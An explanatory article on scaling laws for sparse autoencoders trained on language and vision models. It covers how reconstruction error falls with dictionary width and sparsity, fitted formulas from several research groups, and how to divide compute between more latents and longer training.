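# Scaling laws linking sparse autoencoder width to reconstruction error and downstream usefulness

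## What are width, sparsity and reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers mostly apply SAEs to language models. Each layer of a language model turns every token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called its activation. Single entries of that vector rarely correspond to anything a person can name. Researchers hope that the dictionary's directions are easier to name, and some seem to be. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and for errors in code inside Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

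Whoever trains the SAE chooses how many directions it has. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's open dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, which range from about 16,000 directions to about a million. OpenAI trained dictionaries of up to 16 million directions on GPT-4, and Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet. As the dictionary grows, the sum of directions matches the original activation more closely, and the mismatch shrinks regularly enough that people fit scaling laws to it, like the curves that relate a language model's loss to its size. It is harder to determine whether a closer match also makes the dictionary more useful.

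### Why the dictionaries are so wide

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at nearly right angles to one another grows exponentially with d. The superposition hypothesis is that neural networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent many more features (concepts such as "this text is in French") than they have dimensions.

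*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in tiny networks passing five synthetic features through two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

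Features interfere with each other when there are more of them than dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three feature directions 120° apart in a plane. If only one feature is active, with value 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the feature values exactly. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active. So the scheme works only while few features are active at once.

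If language models work this way, a layer with a few thousand dimensions may represent far more than a few thousand concepts, and a dictionary that lists them has to be much wider than the layer. This hypothesis is uncertain. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes recent evidence that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. SAEs don't strictly depend on the hypothesis, though. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse, faithful and readable decomposition would be worth having even if it missed part of what the model computes.

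### Encoder, decoder and three ways to enforce sparsity

The SAE has two layers. An encoder turns the activation $x$, with $d$ entries, into a list $z$ of $n$ numbers. A decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$. In roughly the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI work on GPT-4:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

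Each of the $n$ units is a latent, and $n$ is the width. A latent's row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction it detects, and its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The vectors $b_{\text{pre}}$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" for the learned unit and "feature" for the concept it may or may not represent, which avoids assuming that every latent represents a concept.

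Sparsity, written L0, is the number of latents with a non-zero value on a given token, usually averaged over many tokens. In Anthropic's three dictionaries, which had 1 million to 34 million latents, L0 was below 300. Training has to keep L0 low while bringing $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. But L0 is a count, and a small change to a weight usually leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't provide a useful gradient for training. The activation function $\sigma$ and the loss together work around this.

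The original recipe uses a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and adds a penalty on the sum of the latents' values (the L1 norm) in place of their number:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives a sparser code, but the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues give the simplest case, with one latent that should output 1 and $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1-z)^2 + z$, which is smallest at $z = \tfrac12$, so the latent outputs half the true value.

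TopK, which Gao and colleagues used, keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. The loss is then just the squared error, and L0 equals $k$ on every token. This makes experiments easy to control, but Gao and colleagues concede that using the same number of latents for every token is probably not optimal.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The loss penalises L0 directly. Because this penalty gives the thresholds no usable gradient, training estimates one from values close to each threshold. L0 can differ from token to token. Gemma Scope's dictionaries use JumpReLU.

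Suppose four latents have values 3.0, 1.2, 0.3 and −0.5 before the activation function, and the 0.3 is noise. A plain ReLU leaves three latents active, including the noisy one. Lowering every offset by 0.3 removes the noise but also reduces 3.0 to 2.7 and 1.2 to 0.9. TopK with $k=2$, or JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5, removes the noise without changing the other two active values. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives essentially this argument for thresholds.

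### One activation, rebuilt from two latents

Take an activation with three entries, $x = (3, 2, 1)$, and let the offset $b_{\text{pre}}$ be $(1, 0, 0)$, which in this example is also the mean activation over the data. Two latents fire, each with the value 2. One writes along $(1, 0, 0)$ and the other along $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The decoder adds up:

$$\hat{x} = (1,0,0) + 2\,(1,0,0) + 2\,(0,\,0.6,\,0.8) = (3,\,1.2,\,1.6)$$

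The reconstruction misses the input by $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$, which has squared length 1. Guessing the mean every time would miss by $(2, 2, 1)$, which has squared length 9. The normalised error is the ratio of these squared lengths, 1/9, or about 0.11.

Reconstruction error is the SAE's mean squared error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation, both measured over a large sample. It is also called normalised MSE or the fraction of variance unexplained. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than predicting the mean. Anthropic reported that its dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance, which is an error of at most 0.35.

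Papers divide the error by different quantities. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides by the squared length of the activation, which is 14 in this example, so the same reconstruction scores 0.07. Error levels from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. Slopes are safer to compare, because a constant factor shifts a curve on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. This holds only approximately for *The Geometric Wall*, which computes the ratio for each token before aggregating.

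The example also shows why an error figure means little without its L0. Without the second latent, the squared miss rises to 5 and the error to 0.56, so allowing one more active latent cut the error by a factor of five with the same dictionary. A narrow dictionary with 100 active latents may well reconstruct better than a much wider one with 20, but that wouldn't show the effect of width. Researchers therefore have to hold L0 fixed or compare whole curves of error against L0. Matching L0 is trivial with TopK, while with ReLU or JumpReLU, researchers train several SAEs at different penalties and interpolate. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), whose *SAEBench* is a standard set of SAE tests, advise covering L0 from 20 to 200, because many downstream scores also change with sparsity. The sensible range has an upper limit because reconstruction becomes trivial and the fitted laws stop applying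 as $k$ approaches the number of dimensions $d$.

### Delta loss, loss recovered and dead latents

Squared error weights all directions of the activation equally, but some may matter more to the subject model (the language model under study). A more direct test is to replace the model's activation with $\hat{x}$ during a forward pass and measure the increase in its next-token prediction loss, called the delta loss.

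"Loss recovered" puts that rise on a percentage scale, with 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for replacing the activation with zeros. Suppose the subject model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.2 with the SAE in place and 12.0 with zeros. The delta loss is 0.2, and the loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output, damages the subject model so badly that even poor reconstructions score high. Delta loss is therefore the more informative measure.

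Some latents never fire, which complicates the measurement of width. A latent is usually called dead if it stays at zero over 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues found about 2% dead in their dictionary of one million latents, 35% at four million and 65% at 34 million, which leaves the largest with roughly 12 million working latents. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead without countermeasures. They reduced this to 7% at 16 million latents, mainly by starting each latent with its detecting and writing directions parallel and by adding a small loss term that trains dead latents to predict what the live ones miss. If the share of dead latents grows with width, a curve of error against nominal width can look flatter than it should.

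### Reading a power law with a floor

At a fixed sparsity, the fitted curves have the form

$$L(n) = A\,n^{-\alpha} + B$$

where $A$, $\alpha$ and $B$ all depend on $k$. The first term is the reducible part of the error, and $\alpha$ is the width exponent. $B$ is the floor, the error that remains in the formula however large $n$ gets. Without a floor, taking logarithms gives $\log L = \log A - \alpha \log n$, a straight line with slope $-\alpha$ when both axes are logarithmic. With a floor, the line bends and levels off towards $B$.

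To see how much the bend matters, suppose the floor is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 0.25, so that a 16-fold increase in width halves the reducible part.

| Width | Reducible part | Total error | Slope from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.200 | 0.300 | |
| 65,536 | 0.100 | 0.200 | −0.15 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.050 | 0.150 | −0.10 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.025 | 0.125 | −0.07 |

The true exponent is 0.25 throughout, but a straight line through any two neighbouring points gives a much smaller exponent, and the underestimate gets worse at larger widths. Zaher and colleagues warn that a fit that leaves out a real floor underestimates the exponent. Two widths aren't enough to detect a floor, since a straight line passes through any two points. They attempted fits with a floor only at layers where SAEs of at least three widths were available.

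### Perfect reconstruction that explains nothing

In the worked example, a dictionary with a latent that writes along $(2, 2, 1)/3$ would have done better. Firing with the value 3, that latent would reproduce the activation exactly on its own, reducing L0 from two to one and the error from 0.11 to zero. One could add such a latent for every activation the subject model ever produces. Gao and colleagues note that, in the limit, an infinitely wide SAE with $k=1$ can reconstruct perfectly "while being completely structure-less and uninteresting". Each latent would stand for one particular activation, so the dictionary would be a lookup table from which nobody would learn anything, even though its error and sparsity would be the best possible.

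Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but any increase in width moves them toward it. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) measures this by counting the bits needed to transmit an SAE's code. Each active latent takes $B$ bits for its value (here $B$ is a number of bits, not the floor) plus $\log_2 n$ bits to identify the latent, so a token takes at most about $L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$ bits. For an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, and 7 bits per value, that is about 1,405 bits, against 5,376 for sending the 768 raw numbers at the same precision (the SAE's version is lossy). By the same formula, going from $2^{14}$ latents to $2^{20}$ adds six bits for every active latent. Matching L0 is therefore necessary when comparing widths, but it doesn't make the comparison entirely fair, because the wider dictionary can use more bits per token.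 Gao and colleagues similarly describe a wider SAE as having a looser information bottleneck, which makes low error easier to reach.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared SAEs with equal reconstruction error on images of handwritten digits. Very wide, sparse dictionaries learned latents that resembled whole digits from the dataset, while narrow, dense ones learned small fragments. A dictionary between these extremes gave the shortest code, and its latents looked like pen strokes.

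If a large enough dictionary can reconstruct anything, the floor, meaning the error that remains at any width, should be zero. Gao and colleagues expected this at first, but they added a floor because the curves fitted substantially worse without one. The floor is best read as an extrapolation from the widths that people have actually trained, not as a proven limit.

A lookup table would have zero reconstruction error, so researchers also test the latents themselves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes sparse probing as a test of whether one latent or a few can predict a known concept, such as a text's language or a person's profession. Steering changes what the subject model writes by adding to a direction in its activations or holding a latent at a chosen value. Automated interpretability checks at scale whether latents have describable meanings. A language model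 writes an explanation of a latent, and the score measures how well that explanation predicts where the latent fires.

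## How fast does reconstruction error fall as latents are added?

Reconstruction error falls slowly as latents are added. The standard fit, by Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, implies that for GPT-4 with 32 active latents per token, doubling the width removes about 11% of the reducible error. That is only about 4–6% of the total error, because the irreducible part stays the same. Other groups have fitted similar curves to text embeddings, image models and Google's Gemma models. The curves have the same general shape, but their exponents are harder to compare than they seem.

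### How OpenAI measured the curve

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model whose activations have 768 entries, and on a series of models with GPT-4's architecture and training setup, up to GPT-4 itself. They read the residual stream three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through the GPT-4 models. They wanted a layer late enough to contain many features but not so late that it specialises in predicting the next token. They rescaled every activation to the same length so that a few very long vectors couldn't dominate the error.

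An SAE's error depends on how long it trains as well as on its width. For the width law, Gao and colleagues trained each SAE to convergence, meaning until its error had nearly stopped improving. This gives the best reconstruction their method can reach at each width, regardless of compute. Training with a fixed compute budget gives a different curve.

Training to convergence also requires a suitable learning rate (the size of each training step) at every width. In experiments, the largest rate that still converged shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, so an SAE 16 times wider needs a rate about four times smaller. Using a single rate for all widths could leave the SAEs at one end of the range poorly trained and give the wrong slope. Batch size mattered much less, since different batch sizes converged to about the same error when the other settings were right.

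Gao and colleagues say that their individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only a coarse set of learning rates. They also used passages of just 64 tokens. Later tokens were harder to reconstruct, perhaps because the residual stream carries more features by then, so errors on long documents may well be higher than the ones they report.

### One formula for width and sparsity

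A separate curve for each value of k would work, but Gao and colleagues found that a single formula describes the whole family:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\,\alpha \,+\, \beta_n \ln n \,+\, \beta_k \ln k \,+\, \gamma \ln n \ln k} \;+\; e^{\,\zeta \,+\, \eta \ln k}$$

For GPT-4, they fitted these values:

| Coefficient | Fitted value | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | −0.50 | Overall size of the reducible part |
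| $\beta_n$ | −0.017 | Effect of width alone |
| $\beta_k$ | 0.26 | Effect of sparsity alone |
| $\gamma$ | −0.042 | How much sparsity changes the effect of width |
| $\zeta$ | −1.32 | Overall height of the floor |
| $\eta$ | −0.085 | Effect of sparsity on the floor |

In this formula $\alpha$ is just a constant, not the width exponent.

The second exponential is the floor, which depends on k but not on n. Because $\eta$ is negative, the floor falls as more latents are active, but only by about 6% for each doubling of k.

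The first exponential is the reducible part. Collecting the terms that contain $\ln n$ turns it into an ordinary power law in the width:

$$e^{\alpha}\,k^{\beta_k}\,n^{\beta_n + \gamma \ln k} = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-w(k)}, \qquad w(k) = 0.017 + 0.042 \ln k$$

Here $w(k)$ is the width exponent. Nearly all of it comes from $\gamma$, the coefficient that links width to sparsity. With $\beta_n$ alone, the exponent would be 0.017 and adding latents would barely reduce the error. Each doubling of k adds about 0.03 to the exponent, so widening the dictionary helps more when more latents can be active. This makes some intuitive sense, since an SAE with very few active latents can use very few of its extra latents on any one token.

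Although $\beta_k$ is positive, increasing the number of active latents, k, lowers the reducible part of the error for any dictionary with more than about 500 latents. This is because k also appears in the $\gamma$ term, which makes its overall exponent $0.26 - 0.042 \ln n$. At 131,072 latents the exponent is about −0.235, so doubling k cuts the reducible part by 15%.

### Working it through for GPT-4

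For k = 32, the natural logarithm of k is 3.466, so the width exponent is 0.017 + 0.042 × 3.466, or about 0.163. The constant in front of the power law is exp(−0.50 + 0.26 × 3.466), or about 1.49, and the floor is exp(−1.32 − 0.085 × 3.466), or about 0.20. With 131,072 latents, $n^{-0.163}$ is about 0.147, so the reducible error is 0.22 and the total error is 0.42. The other rows are calculated the same way.

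| Width | Reducible part | Floor | Predicted error at k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Doubling the width multiplies the reducible part of the error by $2^{-0.163}$, or 0.89, which gives the 11% reduction. Halving the reducible part takes about 71 times as many latents. The 128-fold increase from the top row to the bottom row cuts the reducible part by slightly more than half, but it cuts the total error by less than a third.

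At k = 128, the width exponent rises to 0.221 and the floor falls to 0.18, and the predicted error with 131,072 latents is 0.34. So letting four times as many latents fire lowers the error more than making the k = 32 dictionary eight times wider. By the same formula, an SAE with k = 32 would need about 2.4 million latents to reach 0.34. Raising k is therefore the easier way to reduce error if only reconstruction matters, although a person then has to interpret four times as many latents on every token.

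These predictions are uncertain. The published coefficients have only two or three significant figures, and rounding alone could shift each prediction by about 0.01. More importantly, the 16-million figure of 0.30 is an extrapolation to a fully trained SAE, which Gao and colleagues never had. They trained an SAE of that size on 40 billion tokens, but they lacked the compute to train it to convergence and so left it out of the consistent series. The one-million figure is probably an extrapolation too, since their plot of the joint fit stops short of a million latents.

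The floor makes up two thirds of the predicted error at 16 million latents, and its estimated size depends on a fairly slight bend in the curves. A straight line through the first two rows of the table, with no floor, would give an exponent of about 0.08, half the fitted one.

### Larger subject models are harder to reconstruct

Gao and colleagues also held k at 32 and varied the subject model. They used models from the GPT-4 series, ranging from one pretrained with about a millionth of GPT-4's compute up to GPT-4 itself. Larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their width exponents were smaller, so adding latents reduced their error more slowly.

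GPT-2 small fits the pattern. Gao and colleagues estimate its exponent at about 0.26, so halving the reducible error takes about 14 times as many latents, compared with 71 times for GPT-4 at k = 32. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 small isn't part of the GPT-4 series and differs from it in more than size.

One explanation is that more capable models represent more concepts. Gao and colleagues started from this hypothesis and expected a model as broad as GPT-4 to need a very large number of sparse features. But a larger model may also use more features on each token, in which case 32 active latents would leave more of the activation unexplained, no matter how many latents the autoencoder has. Experiments with fixed k can't separate these two explanations. It would help to know how the exponent changes when k grows with the subject model.

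An SAE trained on a larger model can have higher reconstruction error and still be more useful. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares three sizes of DINOv3, a family of image models, using SAEs with 16,384 latents each. The larger models were harder to reconstruct, but their SAEs recovered more of the concepts people had labelled in a set of test images and matched them more precisely, presumably because the larger models had better concepts to find. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor way to compare SAEs trained on different models, even if it works well for comparing widths on the same model.

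### The exponent also depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity

Gao and colleagues found that, at 128 active latents, error falls more steeply with width for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, so TopK's advantage over ReLU grows as latents are added. At 32,768 latents, TopK already beat both ReLU and ProLU, a relative of JumpReLU. It roughly matched gated SAEs, which determine whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

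The L1 penalty shrinks active latents, which explains some of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs. Gao and colleagues froze each SAE's decoder and its set of active latents, then searched for the latent values that best reconstructed the activation. In ReLU SAEs, these values were larger on average than the encoder's, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK SAEs, the corrections were smaller and had no consistent direction. Even with the corrected values, ReLU SAEs still had higher reconstruction error than TopK SAEs, apparently because they also activated worse latents or had learned worse directions.

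So the width exponent depends on the training method as well as the subject model. A better method could raise it, and the GPT-4 coefficients may be too optimistic for a dictionary trained with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

### The formula stops working when too many latents are active

On GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends began to bend at around k = 256 and had clearly broken down at k = 512, where adding latents reduced the error much less. According to the formula, adding latents should instead help more as k grows, because the exponent keeps growing with k.

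The likely reason is that sparse coding stops being the best strategy. An SAE with 512 active latents can use most of them for the directions along which activations vary most, and keep those latents on for nearly every token. This resembles principal component analysis, which summarises data with a few dense directions. Gao and colleagues looked for such solutions by measuring how often each SAE's most active latents fire, and found many dense latents in some SAEs at k = 256 and more at k = 512. Extra width does little for an SAE like this because rarely used latents contribute little to its reconstruction.

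The formula's floor must also be wrong at large k. Once k reaches the dimension d, a dictionary with only 2d latents, a positive and a negative one for each axis, can reconstruct every activation exactly. The error should be zero, but a floor that drops 6% with each doubling of k is still far from zero at that point. GPT-4's activations presumably have many more dimensions than GPT-2 small's, so the formula should break down at a higher k, but we can't tell from the coefficients where.

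### The same experiment on text embeddings

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, repeated the measurement on text embeddings. A text embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole passage, and search engines use these vectors to find similar passages. They used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, whose embeddings have 1,536 entries, to embed 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine learning abstracts. They then trained separate TopK SAEs on each collection, with 3,072 to 12,288 latents and k from 16 to 128.

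They fitted a power law without a floor and found exponents between 0.12 and 0.18. GPT-4's exponents, which look slightly better, come from a fit with a floor. For a fair comparison, the third column below gives the slope of a straight line fitted to GPT-4's formula over the same widths.

| Active latents (k) | GPT-4 width exponent, with floor | GPT-4 straight-line slope, 3,072 to 12,288 latents | Astrophysics embeddings | Machine learning embeddings |
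|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| 64 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

In this comparison, error falls faster for the embeddings than for GPT-4 in every case except astrophysics at k = 128. That case also breaks the general trend of steeper slopes at higher k, but its fit looks noisy because the measured error rises slightly, from 0.103 to 0.105, between 4,608 and 6,144 latents. For machine learning, the exponent rises with k throughout, as it does in GPT-4.

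The errors are also much lower than for GPT-4. With k = 32 and 12,288 latents, O'Neill and colleagues measured about 0.15 on both collections, while the GPT-4 formula gives 0.52. Any floor for the embeddings at that sparsity must therefore be below 0.15, compared with 0.20 for GPT-4. The lower errors aren't surprising, because abstracts from a single field vary less than the general text that GPT-4 processes.

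The absence of a floor is only weak evidence that none exists, because the widths span a factor of four, and over such a short range a curve with a floor looks almost straight. The datasets are also tiny by the standards of language-model SAEs. Training went through the astrophysics abstracts about 50 times and the machine learning abstracts nearly 90 times, and the widest dictionary has one latent for every 12 machine learning abstracts. O'Neill and colleagues present the errors as final training metrics. If they measured them on the same abstracts they trained on, some of the improvement with width could be memorisation. The smaller collection has the steeper slopes. Memorisation would produce this pattern, but a difference between the two fields could too.

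### Image models, Gemma and other fits

The full six-parameter formula also fits image models. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies it to TopK SAEs on every layer of three vision transformers, namely DINOv2, CLIP and one trained on labelled images. The formula explained at least 99% of the variation in error at every layer, though different layers needed different numbers of latents to reach the same error. This is less impressive than it sounds, because error changes smoothly with width and sparsity, and a formula with six free parameters can fit a smooth surface closely. For comparison, the embedding fits explained over 93% with only two parameters per curve. Still, the result is decent evidence that the functional form isn't specific to text or to OpenAI's models.

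*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) offers a possible explanation for why such different data would give similar curves. It models the total error using two assumed power laws, one for how often each feature occurs and one for how quickly the error on a single feature falls as more latents represent it.

For language models, the closest check on OpenAI's result comes from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries. Zaher and colleagues fitted them layer by layer. At the relative depth OpenAI used, their exponent for 50 active latents is lower than the GPT-4 value of 0.181 by at most about 0.03, which they attribute partly to fitting without an error floor. But GPT-4's formula gives a straight-line slope of only about 0.10 over similar widths, so Gemma's error probably falls faster than GPT-4's when both are compared on the same basis. That would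 agree with the finding that larger subject models scale worse, since GPT-4 is very likely the larger model.

Some other experiments vary width in ways that don't give a comparable exponent. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. They kept the ratio of active to total latents constant, so k rose from 64 to 256 as the dictionary widened. This suited their goal of finding SAEs that still work when cut down to a smaller size, but it mixes the effects of width and sparsity. Under the GPT-4 formula, widening from 16,384 to 65,536 latents with k held at 64 lowers the predicted error from 0.47 to 0.40. If k also rises to 256, the predicted error falls to 0.33, and the apparent slope more than doubles.

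Training length can distort the slope in the opposite direction. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and found that loss recovered generally rises with width in every architecture they tested, not just TopK. But they trained all the SAEs on the same amount of data, and wider SAEs need more tokens to converge. An exponent fitted to results like theirs would probably understate how much extra latents improve reconstruction with enough training.

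## How should compute be divided between more latents and longer training?

If the aim is the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, the published fits suggest splitting any increase in compute about equally between width and training length, or tilting it slightly towards width. Ten times the compute would then allow a dictionary three or four times wider and a training run about three times longer. Training to convergence is a more demanding aim, and on GPT-4 ten times as many latents then takes about 45 times the compute. It isn't obvious which aim is right, because the split that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute may not give the best latents.

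### Why the cost is a product

For each training token, the encoder compares the activation, which has $d$ entries, with each of the $n$ directions that the latents detect. This takes about $d \times n$ multiplications. In a simple implementation, decoding and computing gradients add five more operations of about the same size. The subject model fixes $d$, so compute over $T$ tokens is proportional to $n \times T$, and doubling the width takes as much compute as doubling the training length.

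Sparsity can reduce this compute at most sixfold. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips inactive latents in those five operations, but the encoder still has to compute all $n$ values to find the largest $k$, so compute still grows with $n \times T$. Like Templeton and colleagues, they suggest mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token would use only part of the dictionary.

The product leaves out the compute needed to run the subject model and produce activations, which depends on the number of tokens but not on the width. Extra tokens therefore take relatively more compute for narrow dictionaries, unless researchers store and reuse the activations.

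### What "compute-optimal" means

A combination of width and training length is compute-optimal if no other combination with the same compute gives a lower loss. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using a variant of TopK that keeps 32 latents active on average. The table shows their best results, converted to reconstruction error.

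| Width | 128 million tokens | 640 million tokens | 1.28 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| 32,000 | 0.339 | 0.320 | 0.319 |
| 64,000 | 0.335 | 0.301 | 0.297 |
| 128,000 | 0.327 | 0.289 | 0.280 |

Training 32,000 latents on 640 million tokens takes the same compute as training 16,000 on 1.28 billion, but the error is 0.320 rather than 0.347. Doubling the width and halving the tokens also lowers the error when starting from 32,000 or 64,000 latents at 1.28 billion tokens. Eventually, trading tokens for width stops helping. With 128,000 latents and 128 million tokens, the error is 0.327, slightly worse than the 0.320 from 32,000 latents and 640 million tokens, which takes a quarter more compute.

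Adding latents also reduces error less when training is short. Going from 16,000 to 128,000 latents lowers the error by 0.034 after 128 million training tokens and by 0.067 after 1.28 billion.

Koriagin and colleagues fitted 96 runs with a floor plus two penalties, one for limited width and one for limited data. In terms of error, their formula is:

$$L(n,T) = L_\infty + A\,n^{-0.486} + B\,T^{-0.477}$$

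Here $T$ is an effective number of tokens, which counts repeated activations less than new ones. Without repetition, it is the number of training tokens. With $n \times T$ fixed, the error is lowest when $0.486\,A\,n^{-0.486} = 0.477\,B\,T^{-0.477}$, which makes the best $T$ proportional to $n^{1.02}$. So with ten times the compute, the dictionary should be about 3.1 times wider and trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens.

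The exact split is uncertain. The fit relies on single training runs, all with the same learning rate. Its width exponent of 0.486 is also far above the 0.16 that OpenAI's formula gives for GPT-4 at the same sparsity. Most of that gap seems to come from the fits' different floors, since straight-line fits over these widths have similar slopes, about 0.10 for Llama and 0.09 for GPT-4. Changing the floor would change the exponents and therefore the split.

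### Anthropic's fits measure more than reconstruction

The search for compute-optimal settings comes from research on training language models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) applied it to SAEs on the residual stream of a small four-layer transformer. The researchers varied the width and the number of training steps and tracked the training loss, defined as the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. Other weightings of error and sparsity gave qualitatively similar results.

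Templeton and colleagues then used the same approach on Claude 3 Sonnet. When they divided each compute budget in the best way between latents and training steps, loss fell approximately as a power of compute. The best width and the best number of steps each grew roughly as a power of compute, with width growing somewhat faster, although they caution that this might change at larger budgets. They used the analysis to choose how long to train their dictionary of 34 million latents.

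Anthropic held the learning rate fixed while fitting these trends. It then tuned the rate at several compute budgets, found that the best rate fell roughly as a power law in compute, and extrapolated that trend to the larger runs. Anthropic acknowledges that tuning the rate together with width and training steps might have given a different division of compute.

These results don't give an exponent that can be compared with OpenAI's. Templeton and colleagues left the units off some of their plots because Claude is proprietary. Even with units, the results would not be comparable, because OpenAI fixed the number of active latents and measured reconstruction error, whereas Anthropic's loss can fall when the latents' values shrink, even if reconstruction doesn't improve.

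In an example from Anthropic, training an SAE with half as many latents for twice as long, using the same compute, changed the squared error and the L1 norm by less than 1% but cut L0 by 30%. The two SAEs have nearly the same loss, but anyone who has to read the active latents would probably prefer the narrower one.

Anthropic's researchers warn that loss is an imperfect guide to usefulness and that the relationship may not hold at sufficient scale. Templeton and colleagues found that low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable latents, but they had little confidence that their loss was the best measure. They chose the training length of their largest dictionary to minimise loss, yet most of its latents were dead after training. Dead latents also use compute, so the best division between more latents and longer training might well be different with a training method that kept more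 of them alive.

### OpenAI's objection to compute-optimal training

Gao and colleagues measured the same kind of curve for TopK SAEs on GPT-4, using only reconstruction error. Error again followed a power law in compute, except in the smallest SAEs. But they call the approach "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders.

Minimizing prediction loss for a given compute budget makes sense for a language model, because people train it for its predictions. With an SAE, people want the latents, and reconstruction is mostly a way to learn them. A wider dictionary is a looser bottleneck, so it could reach lower reconstruction error than a narrower one trained with the same compute and still have worse latents.

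This is a good reason not to choose a width by error alone. It applies to any comparison of error across widths, even at convergence, but when every SAE trains to convergence, none gains width at the expense of training. Some evidence also suggests that latents need long training. In OpenAI's SAE with 16 million latents, individual latents began to predict known labels well only after about 10 billion tokens.

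Compute-optimal results also depend more on the details of training than results at convergence do. Gao and colleagues found that batch size and gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, substantially changed the error at a given compute budget but had little effect on the error at convergence. The best learning rate was about four times higher for compute-optimal training than for training to convergence. The best division of compute for one training setup may therefore not suit another. In practice, Gao and colleagues would ideally stop training somewhere between the compute-optimal point and convergence.

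O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings. Error fell as compute to the power −0.11 with 16 active latents and −0.16 with 64, so doubling the compute lowered the error by 7% to 10%. These exponents are close to the ones they found for width, which is unsurprising because they trained every SAE for about 13,200 steps, making the final compute proportional to width. Their results are therefore little help in deciding how to divide compute between more latents and longer training.

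### Ten times the latents, 45 times the compute

For SAEs trained to convergence, Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed grows as about $n^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ on GPT-4. Since compute is proportional to width times tokens, for GPT-4 it grows as

$$C \propto n \times n^{0.65} = n^{1.65}$$

| Increase in width | Increase in tokens | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
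| 2× | 1.6× | 3.1× |
| 10× | 4.5× | 45× |
| 64× | 15× | 955× |

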